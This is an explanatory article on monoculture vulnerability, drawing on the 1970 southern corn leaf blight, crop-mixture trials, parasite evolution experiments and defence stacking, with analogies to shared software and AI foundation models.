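# Monoculture vulnerability in software and AI foundation models

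## What a monoculture is and why uniformity can be a weakness

In farming, a monoculture is a single crop, often a single variety, that covers a wide area. Computer security researchers began using the word in the late 1990s for large numbers of machines that run the same software, and it now also applies to AI products that share an underlying model. In each field, it means a population so alike that most of its members share the same flaw. A disease, attack or mistake that can defeat one member may therefore defeat nearly all of them. The standard example is from 1970, when a fungus spread through a United States maize crop that looked more varied than it was.

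### The corn blight of 1970

Southern corn leaf blight causes tan lesions on corn leaves and, in severe cases, rots the ears. Until 1969 it was a minor disease in the United States. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, an account from Purdue University, traces its spread in 1970. Between late February and June, the blight spread through Florida, Georgia, Alabama, Mississippi and neighbouring states. Moist winds then carried enormous numbers of spores into Kentucky, Tennessee and Missouri, and later into Illinois, Iowa, Indiana and Ohio. By late August the disease had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario.

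Forecasters in July had expected 83.1 bushels an acre. The December estimate was 71.7, about 14% lower. Bauer rounds the drop up to 15%, and it includes drought damage in some areas. Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, put the loss at about 16% of the crop, or some $8 billion in today's money. Robert (2012), in *mapping the 1970 corn blight*, fitted a trend line to each county's yields from 1950 to 1969 and found national production in 1970 about 15% below the trend, which he considered perhaps not so exceptional for a bad year. Smith, Bubeck and Jones of the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred report losses of 50% in some states in *Crop Genetic Vulnerability 35 Years after T-Cytoplasm*, and think that only dry weather in the north and west kept the national figure from being much worse. Shike, in *When the Corn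 Died*, gives a national loss of 25%, which is well above the other estimates and which Robert found plausible only for Illinois.

The fungus spread so far because of how companies made hybrid seed. A hybrid comes from a cross between two inbred lines, and the seed grower has to stop one of them from pollinating itself. Crews used to do this by pulling off the tassels, the male flowers, by hand. Texas male-sterile cytoplasm made that unnecessary. Cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, contains mitochondria, which carry a few genes of their own, and a maize plant inherits it from its seed parent. One mitochondrial gene in the Texas type leaves the plant without working pollen. Seed companies bred this cytoplasm into their lines through the 1960s, and Bauer estimated that 85 to 90% of the corn in American fields in 1970 contained it.

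The same gene had a second effect that nobody knew about when breeders adopted it. It produces a protein, URF13, that sits in the inner membrane of the mitochondria. When certain molecules bind to URF13, it forms pores in the membrane and the cell dies, according to *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility*, a paper on sterility in rapeseed. Race T, a new strain of the blight fungus, made such a molecule, now called T-toxin, which the older and much milder race O did not make. Haridas, González and colleagues (2023), in *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, sequenced four race T strains from widely separated places and found the toxin genes in the same arrangement in each, which suggests that race T arose only once and that a single genetic event in a fungus was enough to put most of a national crop at risk.

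### Variety that hid a shared part

A list of seed varieties did not show any of this. *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity*, from the National Research Council, reprints figures from the inquiry that the US National Academy of Sciences published in 1972. Public breeders had released 197 inbred lines of maize, and six of them went into hybrids on at least 71% of the corn land. That base was already narrow, but the figures understate the exposure because lines that differed in their other genes shared the Texas cytoplasm. Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, saw the problem in the spring of 1970, before the blight reached the Corn Belt in force. He wrote that many different inbred lines were in use, but "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform" (reprinted in Shike).

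An earlier warning had come from a different disease, yellow leaf blight. In UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025), Gayle Worf recalls walking through Wisconsin seed fields in 1968 and finding the female rows, which had the Texas cytoplasm, badly damaged by the blight while the male rows beside them were nearly clean. He and his colleague Deane Arny then planted inbreds that were identical except for the cytoplasm. The plants with the Texas type were susceptible and the others were resistant, which was strong evidence that the shared cytoplasm made them vulnerable. When Worf told seed producers that autumn to go back to normal cytoplasm on vulnerable sites, the chief distributor of inbred seed berated him in front of the meeting.

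Yellow leaf blight is caused by another fungus. The US Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute says its toxin has exactly the same biological specificity as T-toxin, meaning that it also acts on URF13. In *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018) concluded from the two fungi's genomes that they did not exchange toxin genes at the time of the epidemic, although how either fungus first acquired the genes remains uncertain. Two parasites were therefore attacking the same protein within a few years of each other, which makes it hard to blame the whole disaster on one freak mutation.

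Balint-Kurti and Pataky object to the textbook story of a catastrophic blunder by breeders, and describe the epidemic as an unusual and unlucky consequence of a technology that made seed production more efficient. They have a point about race T, since nobody could have predicted when it would appear. But so much corn was exposed because of a long series of commercial decisions, and by the end of 1968 the seed trade had heard evidence against those decisions. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, says the mutation was discovered in the Philippines in 1961, though other accounts treat race T as unknown before the epidemic. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* points out that Victoria blight in oats also struck plants with a gene that breeders had introduced less than thirty years before.

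The National Research Council attributes a crop's vulnerability to uniformity in the trait that controls susceptibility, rather than to uniformity in general. The American chestnut was genetically mixed, but a single fungus nearly wiped it out because the trees shared a susceptibility to it. The Council calls such cases unusual. It also warns that a growing number of varieties on the market is poor evidence of growing diversity, since very similar plants may be sold under different names. The word "diversity" is therefore most useful for differences between systems that change how an attack or error affects them, rather than differences in brand name alone.

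### The vocabulary of flaws and failures

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not want. An exploit is a working method or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and it can appear years after the vulnerability does. The Texas gene, for example, was in American fields through most of the 1960s before a fungus with the right toxin arrived. A patch is a change to software that corrects a flaw. In its glossary of security terms, the US standards agency NIST describes patches as usually the most effective remedy for a software vulnerability and often the only complete one (*patch management*, 2016).

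A variant is one of several systems that do the same job but differ in ways that may stop an exploit for one from working on the others. For race T, corn with normal cytoplasm was a variant, but a rival company's hybrid with Texas cytoplasm was not.

In AI, the shared part is often a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that many products use as their base. A coding assistant, a customer-service chatbot and a tool for summarising contracts may come from three companies and still pass their text to the same foundation model. Buying from all three companies may therefore give a buyer no more diversity than buying from one.

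Correlated failure means that systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose two systems each get 1 task in 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1 task in 10,000, and each is a good check on the other. If they err for the same reason, both can be wrong on as many as 1 task in 100, in which case the second system adds no protection.

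### From hosts and parasites to computers and exploits

In the comparison between crops and computers, the host corresponds to the computer or AI model, the parasite to the exploit and whatever program carries it between machines, and a resistance gene to a defence. In the 1970 case, the Texas gene was the vulnerability, T-toxin was the exploit, and race T was something like a worm, a program that copies itself across a network and takes the exploit with it.

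Biologists call the tendency of uniform host populations to suffer more disease the "monoculture effect". Gibson and Nguyen (2020) note in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* that it presupposes parasites with some genetic specificity, which pass more easily between similar hosts. (The effect they measured varies a good deal between crops, other experimental hosts and wild populations.) If a parasite infects every host equally well, diversity offers no protection. The comparison with software therefore depends on how specific an attack is. An exploit for a memory error in one version of one program is highly specific, but a stolen password or a convincing fraudulent email works whatever operating system the victim uses, so a mixture of systems does little against it.

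The parallel with plant disease is also imperfect, most importantly because human attackers plan. Race T's toxin genes came together by chance, regardless of what American farmers were planting, and the fungus spread because suitable hosts were abundant. A human attacker can find out which operating system or AI model is most common before starting work, test attacks on a private copy, and hold back a finished exploit until it will do the most harm. A well-funded attacker can also prepare exploits for several variants and release them together. Plant disease provides little evidence about this kind of behaviour.

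Software can also be repaired faster than a crop. Hooker noticed symptoms in the autumn of 1969, but the seed for the next season was already in storage. In 1971 the companies had enough resistant and partly resistant seed for about half a crop, according to Shike, and Bauer credits that year's mild outbreak more to cool, dry weather than to the seed. The danger was not over until the 1972 planting season. A software company can send a patch to every machine overnight, and this is easier when the machines are alike. The security specialist Dan Geer, a co-author of the 2003 report that made Microsoft's dominance a security controversy, conceded this advantage of uniformity. His article *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005) credits the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest with probably the first use of "monoculture" in this setting, in 1997. In it, Geer saw only two options: embrace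 uniformity because it allows consistent management of risk, or run from it for the sake of survival. The case for embracing it depends on defenders learning of a flaw in time and on owners installing the patch.

Two installations of the same version of a program are identical down to the last bit, and so are two copies of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Wild plants vary much more, but modern maize comes closer to this uniformity, since all plants of a single-cross hybrid are genetically identical, as the National Research Council points out. Growing conditions still varied in 1970, and drought in the western Corn Belt held the blight back there without any help from resistance. Differences in computers' settings and firewalls give some similar protection, but an attacker who can reach many copies of a program in the same configuration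 can expect an exploit that works on one to work on the rest.

### Three claims, and failures without an attacker

People who warn against monocultures usually make several claims, which can be accepted or rejected separately. One is that uniformity widens the damage a single flaw can do. Another is that uniformity attracts attackers, because a system that nearly everyone uses is a more rewarding target. A third is that attackers need longer to develop ways of defeating a population with several variants.

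The corn blight is strong evidence for the claim about reach, although weather decided how much of the exposed crop suffered. It cannot test the claim about reward, because a fungus does not choose its targets. Geer observed in 2005 that botnets, networks of hijacked computers that attackers assemble automatically, more or less depend on uniform targets. That fits the claim about reward, but it would be just as true if attackers picked targets at random and only the attacks on common systems grew large enough to notice. On adaptation, the National Research Council reasons that a pest has one genotype to overcome in a monoculture and many in a mixed planting. The events of 1970 do not show how long a mixture would have delayed the fungus, because there was no comparable national crop with mixed cytoplasm.

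The claims also point to different remedies. Someone who accepts only the claim about reach may reasonably prefer one well-maintained system with very fast patching, because a flaw that is open for a day does limited harm even if every machine has it. If popularity also attracts attackers, more people will search that system for flaws, and some will keep what they find secret. If variety slows adaptation, fast patching cannot fully replace it, because variety gives defenders more time against flaws they have not yet discovered.

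Many shared failures involve no attacker. NIST's *vulnerability* entry covers weaknesses that a threat source could exploit or trigger, and "trigger" can include accidents. According to the National Research Council, drought and salt can ruin a crop completely, and cold or heat at flowering time can make pollen sterile. Identical plants have the same tolerance for these stresses, so a whole field can fail together. In software, a faulty update can stop every machine that receives it. A foundation model that misreads a certain kind of medical note may misread it in every product that uses the model, on the same day and for the same patients.

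The claim about reach applies fully to accidents, but the claims about reward and adaptation do not, because nobody is choosing a target or learning from failed attempts. A second, different system helps as a backup against accidents whenever its flaws differ from those of the first, but it may also give an attacker who needs only one way into an organisation another set of flaws to try.

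## How genetic variety limits disease in crops and wild hosts

Biologists can test directly whether genetic variety limits disease by growing a uniform population of hosts beside a mixed one, exposing both to the same parasite and comparing the damage. In experiments where researchers assembled the populations themselves, the mixed ones suffered less disease on average, and the difference was largest in crops. Surveys of wild populations show no such pattern, though this is weaker evidence against the effect than it appears.

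### Why an epidemic stalls in a mixed population

Many parasites can infect some genetic types of a host and not others. Suppose a fungus is releasing spores in a wheat field. If every plant is susceptible, any spore that reaches a leaf may start a new infection. If half the plants belong to a variety that the fungus cannot infect, about half of those spores cause no infection. The next generation of infections is then half as large as it would have been, and half of its spores are lost in the same way. In his chapter of *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management*, edited by Mew, Borromeo and Hardy (2001), the plant pathologist Christopher Mundt considers this dilution of spores probably the most important way that mixtures of varieties reduce disease.

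A little algebra shows how much resistance a population needs. Paplauskas (2025), in *A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model*, gives a standard equation for an epidemic in which infected hosts do not recover:

dI/dt = S × λ − (μ + α) × I

I is the number of infected hosts and S the number of susceptible ones. Hosts die of the disease at rate α and of other causes at rate μ. Each susceptible host becomes infected at rate λ, which equals c × v × I/N in a population of N hosts. Here c is the rate at which a host meets others, and v is the chance that a meeting with an infected host passes on the disease. The number of infected hosts therefore grows only while c × v × S/N is greater than μ + α, that is, while each infected host infects more than one other before it dies.

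R0 is the average number of hosts that one infected host would infect if all the others were susceptible. Here it equals c × v/(μ + α). If a share p of the population is resistant, and resistant hosts receive a proportional share of the contacts, this average falls to R0 × (1 − p). An epidemic cannot grow when the average is 1 or less, which requires p to be at least 1 − 1/R0.

With an R0 of 5, the threshold is 80% resistant plants. In a fully susceptible field, one infected plant infects 5 more, those infect 25, and the fifth generation has 3,125. If 60% of the plants are resistant, each infection produces only two more, and the fifth generation has 32. At 80%, each infection only replaces itself, and at 90% the outbreak halves every generation and dies out. The susceptible plants that escape infection do so because their neighbours are resistant.

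A more infectious parasite is much harder to stop this way. With an R0 of 50, the threshold is 98%, and making half the plants in a field resistant hardly slows the disease. Leonard, whose 1969 equations Mundt describes, found that the rate of infection in a mixture depends on the logarithm of the susceptible share. Experiments on several leaf diseases of cereals have confirmed this. The algebra above gives a similar result when infections are counted by generation, because each halving of the susceptible share halves the number of new infections that each infection produces, which lowers the logarithm of that number by a fixed amount.

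A mixture of genotypes can limit disease even if no plant in it resists every strain. Suppose a field contains five genotypes in equal numbers, each strain of a parasite can infect only one of them, and R0, the average number of new infections each infection would cause if every plant were susceptible, is 4. Each infection then causes only 0.8 new ones on average, so every strain dies out. If a single strain instead reaches five uniform fields, each planted with a different genotype, one field loses nearly all its plants and the other four lose none, an average loss of about a fifth. If the farmers had mixed the genotypes in every field, no field could have lost more than a fifth of its plants, and most would have lost far less because the strain could not keep spreading.

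Mixing lowers the average loss in this example only because the parasite has to spread from host to host. If spores from elsewhere had landed on every plant at once, the average loss would have been a fifth with or without mixing, and the only benefit of mixing would have been that no single field was wiped out. Much the same is true when an attacker can send an exploit directly to every computer instead of relying on each victim to infect the next.

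### Rice blast in Yunnan

Zhu Youyong and colleagues tested mixing rice varieties in the fields of whole townships in Yunnan, in southwest China. They published the result in *Nature* in 2000 and also describe the trial in a chapter of the volume edited by Mew and colleagues. The main rice disease in the province is blast, which is caused by a fungus. The widely grown hybrid varieties resisted it well, but glutinous (sticky) rice was losing about 32% to it, and farmers who grew susceptible varieties sometimes sprayed fungicide three to eight times a season.

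In 1997, the researchers first planted different varieties in adjacent fields of about 0.067 hectares each, but the susceptible plots became badly diseased. Farmers in another village modified the design, drawing on a local practice from about 1983, and planted one row of glutinous rice between every four rows of hybrid rice. This worked well enough that the researchers adopted the pattern. The two trials were in different places, so the comparison is loose, but it agrees with theory. According to Mundt, mixtures should generally become less effective as plants of the same variety cluster together, because more of the spores from each plant then land on plants of the same variety.

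In 1998 the row pattern covered all 812 hectares of rice land in five townships. In 1999 it covered 3,342 hectares in ten townships, and some farmers planted six rows of hybrid rice for each row of glutinous rice. The researchers divided a field into three plots at each of 15 sites in 1998, and at 15 sites in each of two counties in 1999: the local mixture, the glutinous variety alone and the hybrid alone. They measured severity as the percentage of branches in the panicle, the grain-bearing head, that blast had killed.

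In 1998, blast severity on the glutinous varieties was 94 to 99% lower in the mixtures than in monoculture, and the 1999 results were similar. The reduction on the hybrids was smaller, at 1 to 25% in 1998 and an average of 59% in 1999. The mixtures produced 826 to 917 kilograms more rice per hectare than the hybrid alone. By the second year, farmers in the trial area needed no fungicide sprays against blast on the leaves or panicles.

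Later summaries of the trial differ. Rice Today, a magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, which took part in the trial, reports a 94% fall in blast severity and an 89% rise in the yield of glutinous rice. The yield figure presumably refers to the land under the glutinous rows, since one row in five could hardly produce more than a whole field. Gibson and Nguyen say the trial halved the damage from blast, a much smaller reduction than originally reported.

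The disease result is hard to dismiss. The monoculture plots were in the same fields as the mixtures, so spores could drift between them, which would normally make the measured difference smaller. The extra yield is less clearly a benefit of disease control, because the farmers added the glutinous rows to a normal planting of hybrid rice, so the mixed fields held more plants. The mixture was also favourable for disease control, because four rows in five were a variety already known to resist blast. If that resistance had been complete, the threshold formula implies it would have stopped any strain with an R0 of up to 5.

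Dilution does not fully explain the reduction in blast, because the hybrid plants also had less of it in the mixtures, where they were as close together as in monoculture. Mundt mentions two other mechanisms that could contribute. A spore that fails to infect a plant may still trigger the plant's defences against later spores, and a mixed canopy may change the conditions around the leaves.

The scheme spread to 42,500 hectares in 2000. It suited Yunnan partly because farmers there harvest by hand and can keep the two kinds of rice apart. Mundt notes that varieties in a machine-harvested mixture have to match in height, ripening time and quality, which limits the choice.

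### Crops, experimental animals and wild populations

A single trial could succeed because of a lucky combination of varieties, weather and disease. Gibson and Nguyen gathered 2,004 effect sizes, each a measure of how disease changed with host diversity, from 102 studies of 81 host-parasite pairings. Averaged over 235 crop experiments, mixtures had 49% as much disease as monocultures (95% confidence interval 42 to 58%). Averaging over the 55 studies that reported those experiments gives 58%, so the usual summary, that mixing halves disease in crops, slightly overstates the reduction.

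In experiments on other hosts, mostly invertebrates such as bees and water fleas, diverse populations had 82% as much disease as uniform ones. The interval is 69 to 99%, which barely excludes no effect.

Gibson and Nguyen attribute the difference mainly to whether the experimenters knew which hosts were resistant. In 54 of the 55 crop studies, they knew beforehand which varieties resisted the parasite, but in 22 of the 25 studies of other hosts they combined genotypes without knowing. Crop resistance also tends to depend on single genes with large effects, so two varieties can differ sharply. Mixtures with unequal proportions did better than equal ones, and experimenters had weighted more than half of the unequal ones towards resistant varieties. As Gibson and Nguyen acknowledge, the crop figure is close to a best case. It comes from mixtures designed against a known disease, so a defender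 who doesn't know which flaw will matter next should expect a reduction nearer 18% than 50%.

Mixing crop varieties can reduce disease without raising yields much. Earlier reviews that Gibson and Nguyen cite found that mixtures yield only about 2 to 4% more than monocultures on average, with a larger advantage where parasites are common. Mixing is like insurance in that its value is easy to miss in years with little disease.

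Experimental plots may understate the benefit of mixtures because, as Mundt points out, they are small, spores blow between them, and researchers often infect them more heavily than nature would. In East Germany, the share of barley land planted with mixtures rose from zero in 1980 to 92% in 1990, while the severity of powdery mildew fell from 50% to 10%, although a ten-year trend can have other causes. The meta-analysis does not support Mundt's point about heavy infection. In the eight crop studies with the fullest statistics, mixing worked better when researchers inoculated the plants directly, and the full set of 55 showed no clear difference.

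In 24 surveys of wild populations, drawn from 22 studies, the average correlation between genetic diversity and disease was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some surveys found strong negative correlations and others found strong positive ones, which offset each other in the average.

The protective effect of genetic diversity can produce either a negative or a positive correlation between diversity and infection. On islands in Michigan, the diversity of each deer mouse population depended largely on the number and kind of mice that first arrived. Parasites did not create those differences, so the less diverse populations had more worms, a negative correlation. Elsewhere, parasites change how diverse the host population is. A parasite that specialises in the most common genotype kills or weakens more of those hosts, so rare genotypes become more common and heavy infection makes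 the population more diverse. Two of the strongest positive correlations came from snails and their parasitic flukes, where other research has found this kind of selection.

This explanation is reasonable but slightly unsatisfying, because almost any survey result would be consistent with the hypothesis. It does have some independent support. The correlation was clearly negative for island populations (−0.46) and for threatened species (−0.54), whose diversity probably depends more on isolation or habitat loss than on parasites, although the data included only three threatened species. Running an experiment and a survey on the same host and parasite would be a better test, but Gibson and Nguyen found that researchers had hardly ever done so.

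### Average damage and the spread of outcomes

Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King (2019), in *Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond agricultural systems*, had found a similar average effect across 23 studies of hosts other than crops. They found that diversity protected hosts against microparasites, such as bacteria and viruses, but not against macroparasites, such as worms, and that the effect was stronger in the field than in the laboratory. Gibson and Nguyen tested both differences on a larger set of experiments and could not confirm either. The two analyses share 14 experimental studies, so their agreement on the average is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent analyses would be.

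Neither looked at how much outcomes vary, which matters to anyone more worried about a disaster than about an ordinary year. Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, pooled 211 effect sizes from the two datasets, leaving out plants, and added this question. His model assumes that a parasite can infect only hosts of a matching genotype, and it predicts the following pattern:

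| | Uniform host populations | Mixed host populations |
|---|---|---|
| **Few parasite genotypes** | Medium average damage, very variable | Low average damage, little variation |
| **Many parasite genotypes** | High average damage, little variation | Medium average damage, medium variation |

The top row is the earlier five-field example. When only one strain is present, a uniform population either matches it or does not, so the outcome is close to all or nothing. When many strains are present, almost any uniform population will match at least one of them, so the damage is reliably high.

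Across all the data, host diversity reduced average damage by 0.29 standard deviations (interval 0.02 to 0.57) and had no overall effect on variability. Among parasites that infect only one host species, host diversity tended to make outcomes less variable when the parasites were uniform and more variable when they were diverse, as the model predicts. Neither tendency was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

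This support is weak. Of the 89 effect sizes with low parasite diversity, 88 came from laboratories, while most of those with high diversity came from the field, so the setting could account for the contrast. One study of bacteria also supplied 49 of the 68 effect sizes for specialised parasites with low diversity. The measure expresses variation relative to the average, so if mixing lowers average damage, relative variation can rise without the worst outbreaks getting any worse. An early honeybee study found that genetically diverse colonies avoided the most severe infections, but according to Paplauskas, researchers later struggled to reproduce this result.

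### What has to be true for variety to protect

The argument for mixing depends on parasite specificity. Paplauskas also found that diversity significantly reduced the success of parasites that infect one host species. For parasites with several host species, the estimates pointed the same way but were smaller and could have been due to chance. Ekroth and colleagues had concluded that diversity protected hosts whatever the parasite's host range. Paplauskas thinks differences in how the studies were classified almost certainly affected such comparisons, and he uses host range only as a stand-in for how closely infection depends on the host's genotype within a species. The dispute over host range therefore remains open, although in theory the more specific parasites are the ones mixing should stop.

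Specificity may not always be necessary. Mundt cites evidence that mixtures sometimes help against nonspecific diseases too, perhaps because some varieties are generally hardier or because mixing them changes the canopy.

The hosts must also differ in the traits that decide whether infection succeeds. Surveys of wild populations usually measure diversity with genetic markers, which may have little to do with resistance. In *Extensive immune receptor repertoire diversity in disease-resistant rice landraces*, Gladieux, Fairhead and colleagues (2024) instead studied the genes for the receptors that plants use to detect parasites. They found high and ancient diversity in these genes among traditional rice varieties from Yunnan, and suggest that it may explain why traditional farming there suffers less disease. Farmers on the province's Yuanyang terraces grow almost 200 types of rice, according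 to *Genetic diversity*, a summary from the French agricultural research institute INRAE. The link between receptor diversity and lower disease is an association, without the side-by-side plots of the blast trial, but it concerns differences that a parasite would encounter.

Even the right kind of genetic difference among hosts may stop only some parasites. In a matching-alleles system, infection requires a close genetic match between host and parasite, so a strain that infects one host genotype fails on most others. In a gene-for-gene system, however, one parasite genotype can infect several host genotypes, and some parasite genotypes can infect all of them, as Paplauskas explains in his 2025 review.

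## Whether host variety slows a parasite's adaptation

A parasite that can infect only one type of host may later acquire an escape mutation, a genetic change that lets it infect a host that was resistant to it. The calculations so far treated the parasite's abilities as fixed while the disease spread. But a mixed population that slows this year's disease is a bad choice if it also produces a parasite able to infect every host in it. The claim that variety slows adaptation therefore needs its own evidence, from experiments in which the parasites evolve.

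Much of that evidence comes from bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. They multiply so fast that a researcher can start 96 separate epidemics on one plastic plate and the next day count how many have produced an escape mutant.

### More targets, but less to gain from each

Suppose the resistant hosts in a population carry eight different resistance genes instead of one. A parasite then needs eight escape mutations to infect every host, which should slow its adaptation. But it has eight places in its genome where a useful mutation can occur, so such a mutation should arise about eight times as often. It is not obvious which effect is stronger.

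Chabas, Lion and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations*, built a model that includes both. A share fR of the hosts is resistant, and these hosts fall into n equally common types, each with its own resistance gene. The other hosts are susceptible. A pathogen with i escape mutations can infect this share of the population:

(1 − fR) + fR × i/n

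Each time a pathogen with i escape mutations reproduces, it has a chance of about μ(n − i) of gaining another, where μ is now the mutation rate at each target (it was a death rate in the epidemic equation above). Escape mutations usually slow the pathogen's spread, so its rate is b(1 − c)^i instead of b. Infected hosts die at rate d. The model also includes chance, since a new mutant starts in a single host and can easily die out even if it would spread on average.

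Chabas and colleagues use the values b = 2.5, d = 1 and c = 0.05. With these values, if 80% of the hosts are resistant, the original pathogen can infect only a fifth of the population, so each infection causes 0.5 new ones and the outbreak fades. If all the resistant hosts are of one type, a single mutation lets the pathogen infect the whole population. Each infection by the mutant then causes about 2.4 others, and a mutant that has infected one host has a 58% chance of starting an epidemic. With four types of resistant host, first mutations are four times as common, but each one raises the share of hosts the pathogen can infect from 20% to only 40%. Each infection by such a mutant causes 0.95 new ones on average, so its descendants die out unless one gains a second mutation in time.

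The extra targets therefore did not make up for the smaller gain in this example. Chabas and colleagues found the same across a broad range of numerical scenarios, in which more types of resistance always made an epidemic less likely. The benefit shrank when pathogens tended to land on the type of host they had just left, much as a mixture of crop varieties protects less when plants of the same variety are clustered.

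Their other result concerns evolutionary emergence, meaning epidemics that take off only because the pathogen evolved. These are most likely when an intermediate share of hosts is resistant, usually the share at the epidemic threshold (60% in this example). With few resistant hosts, an escape mutation brings little benefit, which its drawbacks may outweigh. With very many, the original pathogen dies out after a few infections and has little time to mutate. Partial resistance is still better than none, because without mutation the chance of an epidemic falls steadily as resistance spreads. But epidemics that occur near the threshold are the most likely to depend on an escape mutant.

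### Phages against bacterial immunity

Many bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR, which stores short pieces of virus DNA, known as spacers, and cuts up any incoming DNA that matches one. A phage can escape a spacer if it has a mutation in the stretch of DNA that the spacer matches. This is close to the model because each spacer is a complete defence with its own target. Researchers can also change the variety of spacers in a population by mixing bacteria that are otherwise nearly identical.

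Chabas and colleagues used eight clones of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, each with a different single spacer against the same phage. The phage escaped any one spacer at a rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per replication. They first varied the share of resistant bacteria from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps, and added about 300 phages to each of 96 replicate populations. As predicted, escape mutants appeared most often at intermediate shares. Phages escaped some clones considerably more often than others, although the mutation rates did not differ significantly. This could be because escaping some spacers reduces the phage's fitness more than escaping others.

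They then kept half the bacteria resistant and divided that half among one, two, four or eight clones. The phages multiplied in all of these populations, because the other half of the bacteria had no defence. But the more clones there were, the fewer populations produced an escape mutant. Variety can therefore slow a parasite's adaptation without preventing an outbreak.

An earlier experiment tested much more varied populations. van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues (2016), in *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system*, isolated 48 resistant clones and exposed them to about a billion phages, one clone at a time or in mixtures of 6, 12, 24 or 48. Every population also contained a competing strain that resisted the phage by a different method, an altered cell surface. Escape phages evolved within two days in 43 of the 48 monocultures. They were rarer in the smaller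 mixtures, and the researchers found none in the twelve populations with 24 or 48 clones. The phage quickly died out in every 48-clone mixture.

A large mixture is more likely to include a clone that the phage cannot overcome, and that clone alone could produce some or all of the benefit. Five of the 48 clones never lost to an escape mutant even when grown alone, and three of those five carried several spacers against the phage. Van Houte and colleagues therefore compared each mixture with its own best clone. The mixtures still had a growth advantage of roughly 50% when competing with the surface mutant, so a single resistant clone cannot account for the whole benefit.

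In the same experiments, variety did not help against a phage that could disable the bacteria's immune system. Some phages carry an anti-CRISPR gene, whose product does this. When van Houte and colleagues put such a gene into their phage, the phage persisted at every level of diversity and wiped out the 48-clone populations about as often as the monocultures. The clones had different spacers, but they all depended on the same machinery to use them, much as varied maize lines all depended on the Texas cytoplasm.

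CRISPR is a convenient test system, but it may matter less outside the laboratory. *Streptococcus thermophilus*, another bacterium with CRISPR immunity, develops less varied spacers when it evolves alongside a phage. According to *It is unclear how important CRISPR-Cas systems are for protecting natural populations*, the two then go through a long series of escapes and new defences before the phage disappears. *Resistance mutation supply modulates the benefit of CRISPR immunity against virulent phages* reports that *P. aeruginosa* bacteria seldom survived through CRISPR, and concludes that the system is not highly effective in that species against phages that always kill their host. These findings limit what the experiments can show about bacteria in nature. They matter less for the general argument, which only needs a set of specific defences that a parasite can escape one by one.

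### Mixing defences or stacking them

Someone with two defences, A and B, can give A to some hosts and B to others, or give both to every host. The first approach is mixing and the second is pyramiding. Gandon, Guillemet and colleagues (2024), in *Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, compared them with a third approach, combining, in which some hosts have one defence and the rest have both. Suppose that 70% of hosts are resistant and that, under mixing and combining, they are split equally between the two types. The table gives the share of all hosts that each kind of pathogen can infect:

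| | No escape mutation | Escapes A only | Escapes B only | Escapes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixing** (A and B) | 30% | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| **Combining** (A and AB) | 30% | 65% | 30% | 100% |
| **Pyramiding** (AB only) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 100% |

Under pyramiding, a single escape mutation gives the pathogen no new hosts and may still reduce its fitness. Under mixing, either mutation more than doubles the share of hosts it can infect. A mutant that escapes defence A, for example, can multiply in hosts that have only A, and the more it multiplies, the more chances it has to gain the mutation against B as well.

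For a small mutation rate, Gandon and colleagues give these approximations for the probability of evolutionary emergence after V phages enter the population:

Mixing: 2Vμ × [1 − d/(b(1 − c)(1 − fR/2))]

Combining: Vμ × [1 − d/(b(1 − c)(1 − fR/2))]

Pyramiding: no term in μ, only terms of order μ² and smaller

They apply when the resistant share is above the epidemic threshold and no escape mutants are present at the start. Take b = 1.66, d = 1, c = 0.01, μ = 10⁻⁶, fR = 0.7 and V = 1,000. The threshold is about 40%, so the original phage will die out. A mutant with one escape can infect 65% of the hosts, and each of its infections causes 1.66 × 0.99 × 0.65, or about 1.07, new ones, which is barely enough to spread. The bracket is the chance that such a mutant avoids dying out, and it equals 0.064. Multiplying by 2Vμ = 0.002 gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for mixing, or one introduction in roughly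 7,800.

Combining comes to half that, because only one of the two mutations is useful on its own. For pyramiding, μ² is 10⁻¹². If the factor multiplying μ² is near 1 for each phage, the risk from a thousand phages is about 10⁻⁹, which is about 100,000 times smaller than under mixing.

Mixing works better when more hosts are resistant. With the same values and more than about 78% of hosts resistant, a phage with only one escape mutation cannot sustain itself in the mixture either. The phage then needs two mutations in quick succession, and the pyramid loses much of its advantage. The threshold would be higher for a faster-spreading phage.

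Stacking spacers helps because the probability of a phage gaining two escape mutations at once is the product of two small probabilities. At the mutation rate measured in the *P. aeruginosa* experiments, a billion replications would produce about 280 phages able to escape a given spacer, but the chance of producing even one that had gained escapes from two given spacers at once would be about 1 in 13,000. Layered defences for AI models rely on similar arithmetic, which holds only if the layers fail independently and an attacker cannot work on them one at a time.

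Gandon and colleagues tested the ranking with *S. thermophilus* and one of its phages. One resistant strain carried spacer A, another carried spacer B, and a third carried both. In each population, 90% of the bacteria were resistant. For each arrangement and each dose of phage, they ran 96 replicate populations overnight and then tested whether the surviving phages could infect the resistant strains.

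Escape was least common with pyramiding and most common with mixing. The estimated probability of escape with mixing was 2.17 times that with a combination of B and AB bacteria (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 4.15), but only 1.13 times that with a combination of A and AB (0.60 to 2.13). Both intervals include the predicted ratio of 2, though the second only just does.

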